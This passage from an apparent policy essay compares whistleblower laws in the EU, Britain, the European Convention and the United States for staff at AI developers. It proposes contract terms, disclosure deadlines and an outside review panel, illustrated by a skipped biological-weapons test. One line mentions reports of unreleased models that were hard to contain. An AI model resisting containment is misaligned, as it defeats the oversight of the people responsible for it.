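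Protection for reporting breaches of the Act does not cover a warning about a dangerous model if the company has done everything the Act requires. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to models that a company keeps for internal use. The sources who told Axios about unreleased models that were hard to contain might therefore have had no breach to report, even if they had worked in the EU.

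### British law and lawful dangers

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 applies. The Act covers information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest to disclose and tends to show any of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", so the worker doesn't need to identify a broken law.

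The word "likely" could leave some warnings about AI unprotected. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about breaches of legal duties, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as requiring more than a possibility. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic can't say that an epidemic is likely. She could argue that exposing people to a 5% chance of an epidemic already endangers them. That seems a fair reading of the statute, but a tribunal would have to accept it.

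Section 43G sets the usual conditions for telling the press. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must not act for personal gain, so selling the story would normally forfeit her protection. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to it or to an official body that Parliament has designated for such reports.
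- No designated body covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence.
- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or to a designated body.

Finally, going public must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers whom the worker told, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing or likely to recur, and whether she broke a duty of confidence her employer owed to someone else. If she had reported the matter before, the tribunal also considers what the recipient did about it, or could reasonably have done, and whether she followed her employer's procedure.

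Section 43G is easier to invoke than the directive's ordinary route, but its outcome is harder to predict. One ignored email to a manager can be enough to meet the third condition, and the employee does not have to contact an authority or wait a fixed period. The biologist, whose board ordered a second evaluation and gave its reasons, would also meet that condition. But she would probably struggle to show that publication was reasonable, and she would find out whether she had succeeded only after publishing.

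Section 43H removes the need for any earlier report when the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The tribunal decides whether the problem was that serious, so an employee's sincere belief isn't enough. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and the tribunal gives particular weight to who received it. An employee who gave a specialist reporter a summary would be in a better position than one who posted the files online.

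A contract can't take these rights away, because section 43J makes any such term void. The Act doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

The open letter left unresolved whether someone may go public because the company ignored a colleague's warning. Under Article 15's ordinary route and the third condition of section 43G, the person who publishes must be the one who reported. If someone other than the sender gave The New York Times the ignored emails about monitoring, that person would have had to use one of the exceptions.

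### The European Court of Human Rights

Britain and all the EU's member states also belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The court in Strasbourg worked out how this applies to whistleblowers in *Guja v Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's public prosecutor, gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians and officials had interfered in a case against police officers. The prosecutor's office dismissed him. The court found that his superior had known about the pressure for months without showing any sign of responding, and that the dismissal violated Article 10. It weighed six factors:

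- whether he had another effective way of raising the matter
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the damage to the employer
- his motive
- the severity of the punishment

*Heinisch v Germany* (2011) applied the same test to an employer governed by private employment law. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in a Berlin care home, had repeatedly told management that the home was understaffed. She then filed a criminal complaint for fraud, and the company dismissed her after supporters circulated a leaflet about the dispute. Prosecutors dropped the fraud case, but the court did not count this against her, because a person who reports in good faith can't know how an investigation will end. It found that Germany had failed to protect her freedom of expression, because the German courts had upheld her dismissal.

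In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the court considered the disclosure of conduct that broke no law. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The tax arrangements were part of PwC's ordinary business. Luxembourg's courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. They reasoned that his documents added too little to what the press had already published to justify the harm to PwC.

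The court's Grand Chamber disagreed by twelve votes to five. It held that the public interest can cover conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and even a matter whose harm to the public is reasonably disputed. It also accepted that an internal report would achieve little when an employee objects to her company's lawful, everyday practices. She may then need to report outside the company at once, and if necessary to the media.

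An employee who thinks her company's whole approach to training is reckless is in a similar position to Halet, because compliance officers don't investigate a company's basic business strategy. But Halet also won partly because his documents were authentic and the public benefit outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients. Someone who published a training method would fare badly under the same balancing test, and someone who published model weights would fare much worse.

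Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds governments rather than companies, but an employee can ask a national court to interpret employment law in line with it. If that fails, she can bring a case against her country at the European Court of Human Rights. This can take years. Raphaël Halet gave a journalist documents from his employer, PwC, in 2012 and won his case against Luxembourg more than ten years later.

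### The air marshal and the auditors

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed marshals about a possible plot to hijack airliners, and within days sent them a text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an official in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter about the cancellations. After the story appeared and members of Congress complained, the TSA reversed the decision within 24 hours. It later fired him for revealing sensitive security information.

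In *Department of Homeland Security v MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the whistleblower. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It doesn't restrict whom they may tell, unless the information is classified or its disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". TSA regulations did prohibit MacLean's disclosure, but the court held that an agency's regulation does not count as a "law" under the Act. Otherwise, an agency could remove the protection by writing a rule. The government warned that the ruling would endanger public safety, and the majority answered that Congress or the president could deal with that.

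MacLean first reported the danger to a supervisor and a watchdog, and both declined to act. The statute doesn't require employees to try any official channel before going public. His case is an unusually clear example of publicity leading to a correction, since the agency dealt with the danger a day after the story.

Two Boeing auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, had no such statute to rely on. They worked on the company's compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law Congress passed after Enron collapsed. They complained to managers about Boeing's auditing practices and then spoke to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, which published an article about weak computer security at the company. Boeing dismissed them for giving information to the media without permission.

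In *Tides v Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the firing of auditors who had disclosed information to a newspaper. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. The auditors argued that a newspaper story can lead to an investigation by Congress or a regulator. This is often true, but the court declined to extend the list to newspapers. It noted that Congress had used much broader language to protect federal employees.

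The decision binds federal courts in California. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may already protect staff at listed companies with AI products who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Anthropic employees therefore gained some protection when the company listed on Nasdaq. It covers, for instance, telling the SEC that the company has misled investors about safety, but not telling a journalist the same thing.

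This pattern has exceptions. In *Donovan v R.D. Andersen* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that the workplace safety statute protected an employee who had spoken to a newspaper, but that statute concerns dangers to workers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), calls letting employees go directly to the public unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong, since MacLean won, but it is nearly right about private companies.

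### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first American state whistleblower law specifically for frontier AI. A developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. These protections do not cover disclosures to the press or the public.

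The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm from a model that might help a criminal poison a family of five would be far below this threshold.

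The other ground, a violation of SB 53 itself, is useful because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which lied about its model's ability to carry out devastating cyberattacks, would now be breaking California law. An employee could report the lie to the attorney general, but the company could still dismiss her for telling a newspaper.

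SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not qualify. However, California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report suspected legal violations to the government. According to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, the federal bill is better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure.

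Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Staff don't have to use this process before they go to the attorney general. The monthly update does give them a date after which silence clearly counts as a failure, while OpenAI's own policy on safety concerns sets no such date. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received, so the public will learn that staff have concerns, but probably not what those concerns are.

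New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, is wider in some respects. It protects current and former employees and some contractors in any industry who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York because most states protect only reports of legal violations.

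The statute covers reports to a supervisor or to a public body, such as an agency, a legislature or the police, but not to the press. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in any of the following circumstances:

- The danger is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that telling her supervisor would lead to the destruction or concealment of evidence.
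- She reasonably believes that it would lead to physical harm to someone.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.
- The conduct could endanger the welfare of a child.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates frontier developers but has no whistleblower protections, so AI employees in the state will still depend on section 740.

### The federal bills

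Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against current or former employees and contractors who give information to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. An employee could go straight to the government. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

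The bill covers violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology (the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board), and failures "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the last category the most important because it protects people who can't identify a law that was broken.

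Gitau and colleagues want to delete the condition about failing to respond. If it stays, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They are right about confidential reports, because a regulator can find out for itself whether the company responded well and loses little if it did. The condition makes more sense for public disclosure, which is harder to undo, and there it resembles the open letter's requirement that other processes have failed.

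The bill lists almost the same recipients as Sarbanes-Oxley, so a court would probably read the list as the Ninth Circuit did in *Tides* and exclude the press. In a press release from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, worried that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. The bill would help insiders inform regulators, but it wouldn't protect those who inform independent researchers or the public directly.

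Another gap affects employees of independent evaluators, who may find that a developer has misreported test results but usually don't work for that developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues add that unpaid outside testers depend on access that a company can withdraw when it dislikes what they find.

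The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and it had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original proposal already named contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. Neither version protects disclosures to the press or the public. Congress had not enacted the defence bill by early December, so the amendment was not yet law.

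The other federal proposal with whistleblower terms is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It has the same list of recipients and defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. However, it also covers the kinds of disclosures described in the Whistleblower Protection Act, the statute that protected MacLean. An employee could therefore argue that she may report a substantial and specific danger even if it breaks no law. A company could reply that the older statute is about federal employees and that Congress should have said so plainly if it meant to cover private ones. Even if the employee won, she could report the danger only to the listed recipients, whereas MacLean could go to a reporter.

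The draft would also require large developers to undergo audits by licensed independent auditors. Those auditors are not on the list of protected recipients, so an employee who approached one on her own initiative would have no clear protection. The auditors' reports to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Laws of general application, which clearly include New York's section 740, would survive. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that the law's whistleblower rules had lapsed along with its safety rules. Transparency International U.S. (2025) joined a coalition that opposed trading state laws for federal whistleblower protection in this way. The coalition pointed out that employees would have fewer violations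 to report once the state laws were gone. The draft had not become law by December 2026.

Gitau and colleagues are the only ones among these reformers to propose specific terms for going public under American law. They would amend the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect an employee in any of three situations:

- She has reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
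- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

This is looser than Article 15 because an employee could go public after a failed internal report, without first reporting to an authority. It excludes classified information but not hazardous information, so it could cover disclosure of a private company's unclassified method for making a pathogen more infectious.

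### The laws compared

| Law | Press or public? | Other recipients | Threshold | Prior steps and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Company, authorities | Breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Report to an authority and wait three to six months, except for imminent danger, or if that route risks retaliation or is hopeless |
| UK, section 43G | Yes, if reasonable | Employer, designated bodies | Legal breach or danger to health or safety, among others | Earlier report, except where she fears punishment or, if no designated body exists, loss of evidence |
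| UK, section 43H | Yes, if reasonable | As above | Exceptionally serious problem | None |
| European Convention, Article 10 | Yes, after weighing six factors | Any | Public interest, even if the conduct is lawful | Other channels, unless they would be ineffective |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, but for federal employees only | Any | Legal breach or substantial and specific danger, among others | None, but excludes classified information and disclosures a statute forbids |
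| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Federal agencies, Congress, company | Securities violations and certain frauds | None |
| California, SB 53 | No | Attorney general, federal authorities, company | Breach of SB 53 or catastrophic danger | None |
| New York, section 740 | No | Public bodies, supervisor | Legal breach or substantial and specific danger | Tell a supervisor before a public body, with five exceptions |
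| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence bill amendment (not enacted) | No | Federal authorities, Congress, company | Federal breach, security lapse, or poor response to a substantial and specific danger | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | Federal authorities, Congress, company | Federal breach, and arguably a substantial and specific danger | None |

### What a company's permission would add

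In the European Union, a company that adopted the fourth principle would mainly protect warnings about dangers that break no law, including those from models it never puts on the market. It could also let staff go public without first waiting months for an authority to respond. The directive may already provide most of the protection for staff who disclose a skipped evaluation of a model on sale, and a company can't override it with stricter terms.

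British employees already have a route to the press for dangers that break no law, so a company's permission would do more to make their protection certain than to widen it. A Google DeepMind researcher now has to guess whether a tribunal will later think she acted reasonably. She would have much less to guess if the company had told her in advance that 30 days without a response to a serious safety concern counts as a failure of the internal process. People who pass on a colleague's ignored warning have the weakest position under section 43G, and the permission could cover them too. The Convention may eventually protect them, but finding out could take ten years, and few employees can wait that long.

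In the United States, a developer's permission to disclose risks publicly would provide nearly all the protection its employees have for doing so, because no statute gives them a general right to warn the public. California employees can report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, and New York employees can report lesser ones to a public body, but in both states a company can usually dismiss them for giving the same facts to a newspaper. The federal bill would extend confidential reporting to employees in every state, but it would not protect them when they go to the press.

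A written promise would also help Americans who already have rights but don't know it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad confidentiality agreements deter staff from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because staff don't know that. With a written promise, employees could learn from their own contracts that they may speak, and when, without having to know about *Tides v Boeing*.

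## How the permission could be limited

To adopt the fourth principle, a company would have to turn a few sentences of the open letter into terms that an employee could follow without a lawyer. Saunders expected that this "would require ironing out more details". Loose terms would protect more mistaken and harmful disclosures, while strict terms would leave more employees unsure whether they were protected, and they would usually keep quiet as a result.

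### Who may speak, and about what

The open letter covers current and former employees. OpenAI's policy on internal reports covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, but it mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. A company could sensibly cover all these groups, since they may see the same documents. Its promise would protect contractors employed by another firm less, unless the company required that firm to accept the same terms.

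It makes more sense to limit what employees may disclose than to limit which employees may disclose it. A company might prefer to cover only its safety staff, on the theory that fewer people will make fewer mistakes. California's legislators similarly narrowed who is eligible for protection in late amendments to SB 53, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. But the person who notices a missing test could easily be the engineer who puts the model online, and she might not know whether her job counts.

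Some employees will have taken part in what they report, as between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had. An engineer who skipped a test on her manager's orders is probably the best witness to it, but a company can hardly promise that reporting a lapse will excuse it. The company could promise to treat her no more harshly than colleagues who did the same and didn't report it.

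The risk also has to be serious enough. A company could permit disclosure whenever it broke one of its public safety commitments, a rule that would be easy to apply. Wilson and colleagues would protect reports to the government about such breaches. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. A voluntary permission would have the same flaw, because the developer with the strictest safety framework would give its employees the most grounds for disclosure. LawAI notes that existing American statutes instead base protection on how serious and how likely the danger is.

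That approach might exclude a skipped test, since nobody knows whether an untested model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the skipped test, but an employee who thinks her company is reckless could believe that disclosing almost any embarrassing fact would reduce the risk. A company could instead let employees disclose evidence of a serious danger and evidence that it skipped a check meant to detect one. This would cover a skipped test of the model's ability to help make weapons, but not a skipped test of its politeness.

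An employee may also be wrong about the facts. Employees could not rely on a promise to protect only true disclosures, since none of them sees everything, but protecting every sincere belief would also protect careless people. OpenAI's policy requires a reasonable belief for internal reports and excludes claims that a person knows to be false. The same standard could apply to public disclosure, provided that the employee takes account of the company's reply. Suppose she reports that nobody ran a test, and the company shows her the records of another team that ran it. Her belief would no longer be reasonable, and she would lose her protection if she published it. A company with a good answer would therefore have a strong reason to give it to her quickly.

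### A deadline borrowed from computer security

A researcher who finds a flaw in another company's software usually tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Some of the best evidence for deadlines comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Before the team existed, its researchers had let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

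By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and makers had fixed 95.5% of them before the deadline expired. In February 2015, the team began allowing 14-day extensions. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. About one in eight of these fixes therefore came during the extension, which suggests that makers work to whatever date the team sets. This is not a controlled comparison, and the team acknowledges that some makers fix the flaws it reports before others that have no deadline.

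An AI company could set a similar deadline when an employee reports a concern, so that both know the date on which she can go public.

Security researchers are now shortening their disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. Both organisations reason that a flaw is now unlikely to stay secret for 90 days because AI helps other people find it quickly.

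That reason doesn't apply to most employee warnings, because outsiders are unlikely to discover a skipped test. The argument for a short period is that customers are using the model in the meantime. In Beri and Baker's cases, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, which makes 90 days look quick. But a developer may replace a model within months, so the 30 days in Saunders's example seem more sensible. Silvanovich reports that software makers have warned that companies may stop trying if they can't meet a tight deadline. An AI company could therefore have one 14-day extension if it was making progress, which is what Anthropic offers software maintainers.

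Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about how severe a flaw is. An AI company should not copy this rule for reports about itself. It could call them minor to give itself longer to answer, which a single response period for all reports would prevent.

The company also has to decide whether staff may still speak publicly if it responds well to their concern. Project Zero will now publish on the due date whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw, partly because the team often had to negotiate over what counted as fixed. An AI company could likewise let its staff speak after 30 days, whatever it had done by then. This would avoid disputes over whether its response was adequate. But it would go further than the fourth principle, which applies only after a failure, and it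 would give managers less reason to respond well. It is probably better to let staff speak only if the company fails to respond adequately, and to have someone outside the company judge the response.

A deadline works only if somebody is prepared to publish when it passes. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had not published some serious flaws by their 90-day deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. These figures don't show that deadlines fail, because many of the reports may have been recent and volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software. But an employee who could lose her salary would probably hesitate to publish even more than a large company did.

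### When 30 days is too long

Anthropic aims to publish flaws after seven days if attackers are already using them. An AI company could use the same period when its model is already causing harm, but seven days is too long when the harm is only a day or two away.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that on a government AI project, junior technical staff should be able to halt a training run at once, but extending the halt should require increasingly senior approval. A company could adapt this idea. An employee who believed a launch was about to cause serious harm would call an outside reviewer, who could ask the company to hold the launch for 72 hours. If the company agreed, the reviewer would use the time to decide whether the danger justified going public before the 30 days were up. If the company refused, the employee could go public immediately.

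Delaying a launch for three days while a reviewer examines an employee's concern would let a company resolve a false alarm at fairly low cost, though delaying a flagship model would still cost money. The reviewer would need to reject requests for a delay that came without evidence, or one anxious employee could delay every launch.

### Review before publication

An independent reviewer could also check what an employee wants to publish. The process might have four steps:

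1. She sends the reviewer her draft, and says where the company keeps the evidence for each claim.
2. The reviewer shows the company the confidential passages, without her name, and gives it a few days to object.
3. The reviewer removes anything that must stay secret and explains why.
4. If she publishes only the approved text, the company can't later punish her for revealing too much, unless she deceived the reviewer.

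The permission could require a reviewer to check the employee's draft before publication. This would give the company a chance to catch dangerous details, and the employee would know whether she was allowed to publish before she took the risk. The reviewer would decide whether the company's process had failed and whether the draft revealed too much, but not whether she was right about the danger. Otherwise, she would have to prove her whole technical case before she could tell anyone about it.

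Some material should stay secret however badly the company has behaved. This includes the weights of a powerful model, working attack methods, instructions for making weapons, test questions that would teach someone to make them, and the location of an unpatched flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a poor model here because it normally ends with the technical details being published. A company should define this category by the harm publication could do, not by its own confidentiality labels.

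Trade secrets call for a different rule, because disclosing them would mainly harm the company that failed to respond. The company could exclude all trade secrets from the permission, as OpenAI does, or include them all, as Saunders would. A middle option is to let the reviewer approve disclosure of a trade secret only when the warning would make no sense without it. This would also protect the company's legal position, because if staff could publish secrets on their own judgement, a competitor might argue in court that the company had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

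For every other confidential detail, the reviewer would ask whether readers need it to understand or believe the warning. A paraphrase is usually enough, and a date can often replace a document. If the evidence has to stay secret, the reviewer could add a sentence confirming that it has seen the records, so that readers don't have to rely only on an anonymous employee's word.

The reviewer must not need the company's approval. In a version of its policy on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, Anthropic supports outside researchers' right to publish flaws in its systems but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing. That may be reasonable for a flaw that Anthropic is eager to fix, but the same rule would let a company block a warning about its own conduct.

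The American nuclear regulator offers a model for choosing reviewers. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a panel of three examines technical dissent there. Ideally, its members have relevant expertise and work outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can also appeal. An AI company would need panel members from outside the company. It could choose one member and its staff another, and those two could choose the third. Majority decisions would prevent one timid member from blocking the other two. The company would have to pay the panel in advance so that it couldn't withhold payment if it disliked the members.

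The panel would also need a deadline, perhaps seven days. If it missed the deadline, the employee could publish everything except passages the company had identified as hazardous. Employees could abuse the process too. Saunders describes someone filling a whistleblower form with intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping it will leak. The panel would have to keep submissions confidential and discard anything unrelated to the risk.

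### A public statement without the details

Saunders's independent organisation could also announce that it had received serious concerns, without giving the details. Google's Project Zero has tried something similar with software flaws. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publish the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. He called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) records only that the team reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on 17 July 2025 and that the deadline would expire on 15 October.

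Willis argued that nobody should be alarmed to hear that software has flaws, because all complex software does. A notice about an AI company would be harder to shrug off. Readers couldn't tell whether it concerned a missing form or a dangerous model, and shareholders might assume the worst. The organisation would have to make clear which of these it was saying:

- It has received a concern about, for example, safety testing.
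- It has examined the evidence and considers the concern serious.
- The deadline has passed without an adequate answer from the company.

It could publish the number of concerns in a regular table covering every participating company, so readers could learn how many are normal. The other two statements would be accusations against the company, so the company should be able to publish a reply alongside them.

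Such a statement puts much less at risk than a newspaper article, and the organisation can issue it automatically when the deadline passes, so publication doesn't depend on anyone's courage that day. Customers, legislators and journalists would know what to ask about. But the public could not check the claim, and an unfairly accused company could not fully rebut it without revealing the details. In a small team, even the words "safety testing" might identify the employee. The organisation could reduce that danger by using broad categories and delaying the first notice. It would also need a contractual right to publish without the company's permission, since the company could otherwise threaten to end its access.

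### Making the promise bind

If the permission existed only in a company policy, managers could rewrite the policy. A company that meant to keep its promise would put the permission in each employee's contract and state that it overrides the confidentiality terms, the staff handbook and the company's right to dismiss people at will. It could send former employees a signed commitment, much as OpenAI emailed many of its former employees in 2024 to release them from non-disparagement terms.

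The permission needs a separate clause to protect employees' equity. Saunders complained in 2024 that OpenAI had not said whether it might stop its critics from ever selling their shares. Staff at a private company often can't sell unless the company arranges it, so barring them from sales can hurt them almost as much as cancelling their shares. The clause should rule out both, along with any forced sale at a low price. The company could also agree to let unvested shares keep vesting until an arbiter had settled any dispute.

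The company would also promise not to sue, or pay anyone else to sue, over an approved disclosure for breach of confidence, misuse of trade secrets or copyright infringement. Advance consent is particularly useful against a trade secret claim, because disclosing a secret with the owner's consent is not misappropriation.

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A contract could presume that any dismissal within a year of a protected disclosure was retaliation, unless the company proved otherwise. This would make it harder to dismiss poor performers who had gone public if the company had not kept dated records of their work.

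An independent arbitrator, chosen jointly by the company and the employee, could decide such disputes faster than a court. The employee would need to keep her salary until the ruling. Similarly, AIWI wants the federal bill to let a court order temporary relief once it finds reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The arbitrator would also need the company's files. AIWI notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't use attorney-client privilege to withhold discussions of reports and investigations, so the contract should require the company to hand these over. Companies appear before arbitrators much more often than any employee does, which could bias arbitrators in their favor. Arbitration is usually private, so publishing a summary of each ruling would help outsiders spot such bias.

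A contract survives the departure of the executives who signed it, but their successors could leave the clause out of new contracts or press existing staff to give it up. The company could promise a year's public notice of any change and agree that no change would apply to earlier events. It could also require any buyer of the business to take on the promise. These protections wouldn't help much if the company went bankrupt.

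### What a company cannot waive

A company can give up only its own rights. If an employee's evidence includes a chipmaker's designs or a customer's data, the chipmaker or customer can still sue her. The company could offer to pay her legal costs, but it couldn't stop the case. The reviewer should therefore remove other firms' information unless the warning is about that information.

The government decides who may export controlled technology, and posting a file online can make it available in every country. A company's permission would be no defence to a charge of breaking export law, or of disclosing classified information. An employee may not show classified information even to a reviewer who lacks clearance, and would have to take it to an official whom the law authorises to receive it. A company also cannot waive its customers' privacy rights, a court order, the rules against insider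 trading, or a colleague's right to sue for defamation. The contract should state these limits plainly, because an employee might otherwise think that the company's promise protected her from all legal action.

### A skipped test, day by day

Suppose a developer adopts these terms. Its published safety framework requires it to test, before releasing each new model, whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A new model goes on sale on 1 March, and an engineer, Marta, finds that nobody ran the test.

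In a similar case in 2022, a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India included GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to Warren and Trahan's 2024 letter to Sam Altman. Microsoft first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny.

| Day | What happens | What Marta may tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She finds no record of the test | Her opinions, but nothing confidential |
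| 2 March | She reports anonymously to the board, the California attorney general and the independent panel, and the 30 days begin | No change |
| 4 March | The company acknowledges the report, which does not stop the clock | No change |
| 17 March | After 15 days without a real answer, the panel contacts the chair of the board | No change |
| 22 March | The company replies that the release "followed the appropriate process". The panel asks for the test records and receives none. Marta submits a draft | No change |
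| 29 March | The panel returns the draft with two passages removed | No change |
| 1 April | The 30 days end, and the panel confirms that the company has not given an adequate answer | The approved text |

In her report, Marta names the test, the framework section that requires it, the release date and a message in which a manager wrote that there was no time. She tells the panel where the records are, and the company has to preserve them. She doesn't take copies home, because that could break security rules. OpenAI, for instance, treats moving documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects doing so.

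On 1 April she gives a newspaper this statement: "The company released its model on 1 March without running the biological weapons test that its own framework requires. I reported this on 2 March. The company has not produced a test result or said when it will run the test." The panel adds that it has seen the records. She can also say that a manager blamed the schedule.

The panel removed the manager's name, because readers don't need it, and two of the test questions, because they could help someone make a weapon. The employee may not discuss customers or unrelated projects. If she adds the questions back, the company may punish her for that.

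If the company had run the test on 12 March, found that the model passed and shown her the result, her permission would never have begun. The public would have learned at most that somebody had raised a concern about testing. The drawback is that a company could make a habit of running tests only when someone complained. The regular table of concerns would give outsiders some chance of noticing this.

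### If the facts were different

Suppose Marta discovers the missing test two days before the launch, and in a colleague's informal trial the model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen. She calls the panel, which asks the company for a 72-hour delay, but the company refuses. She may then go public immediately after a quick check for hazardous details. She can say that the company is about to release a model that did badly in an informal trial and has not had the required test, but she can't publish the prompts. After the launch, she should mention only the missing test, because criminals who heard that the model gives such instructions would know to try it.

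In another version, the board investigates, agrees that nobody ran the test, and consults outside biologists. They conclude that the test was unnecessary because the model is so similar to its predecessor, which passed. The board gives Marta their reasons, and she disagrees. The process has worked on the question of danger, so her disagreement does not trigger the permission. But the company told the public that it would run this test on every new model. If it leaves people believing that it did, its answer is inadequate on that point, even if the biologists' reasoning is sound. The company could correct this by announcing the exception itself. If it had not done so by the deadline, Marta could disclose publicly that it skipped the test, and the panel would require her to include the board's explanation.

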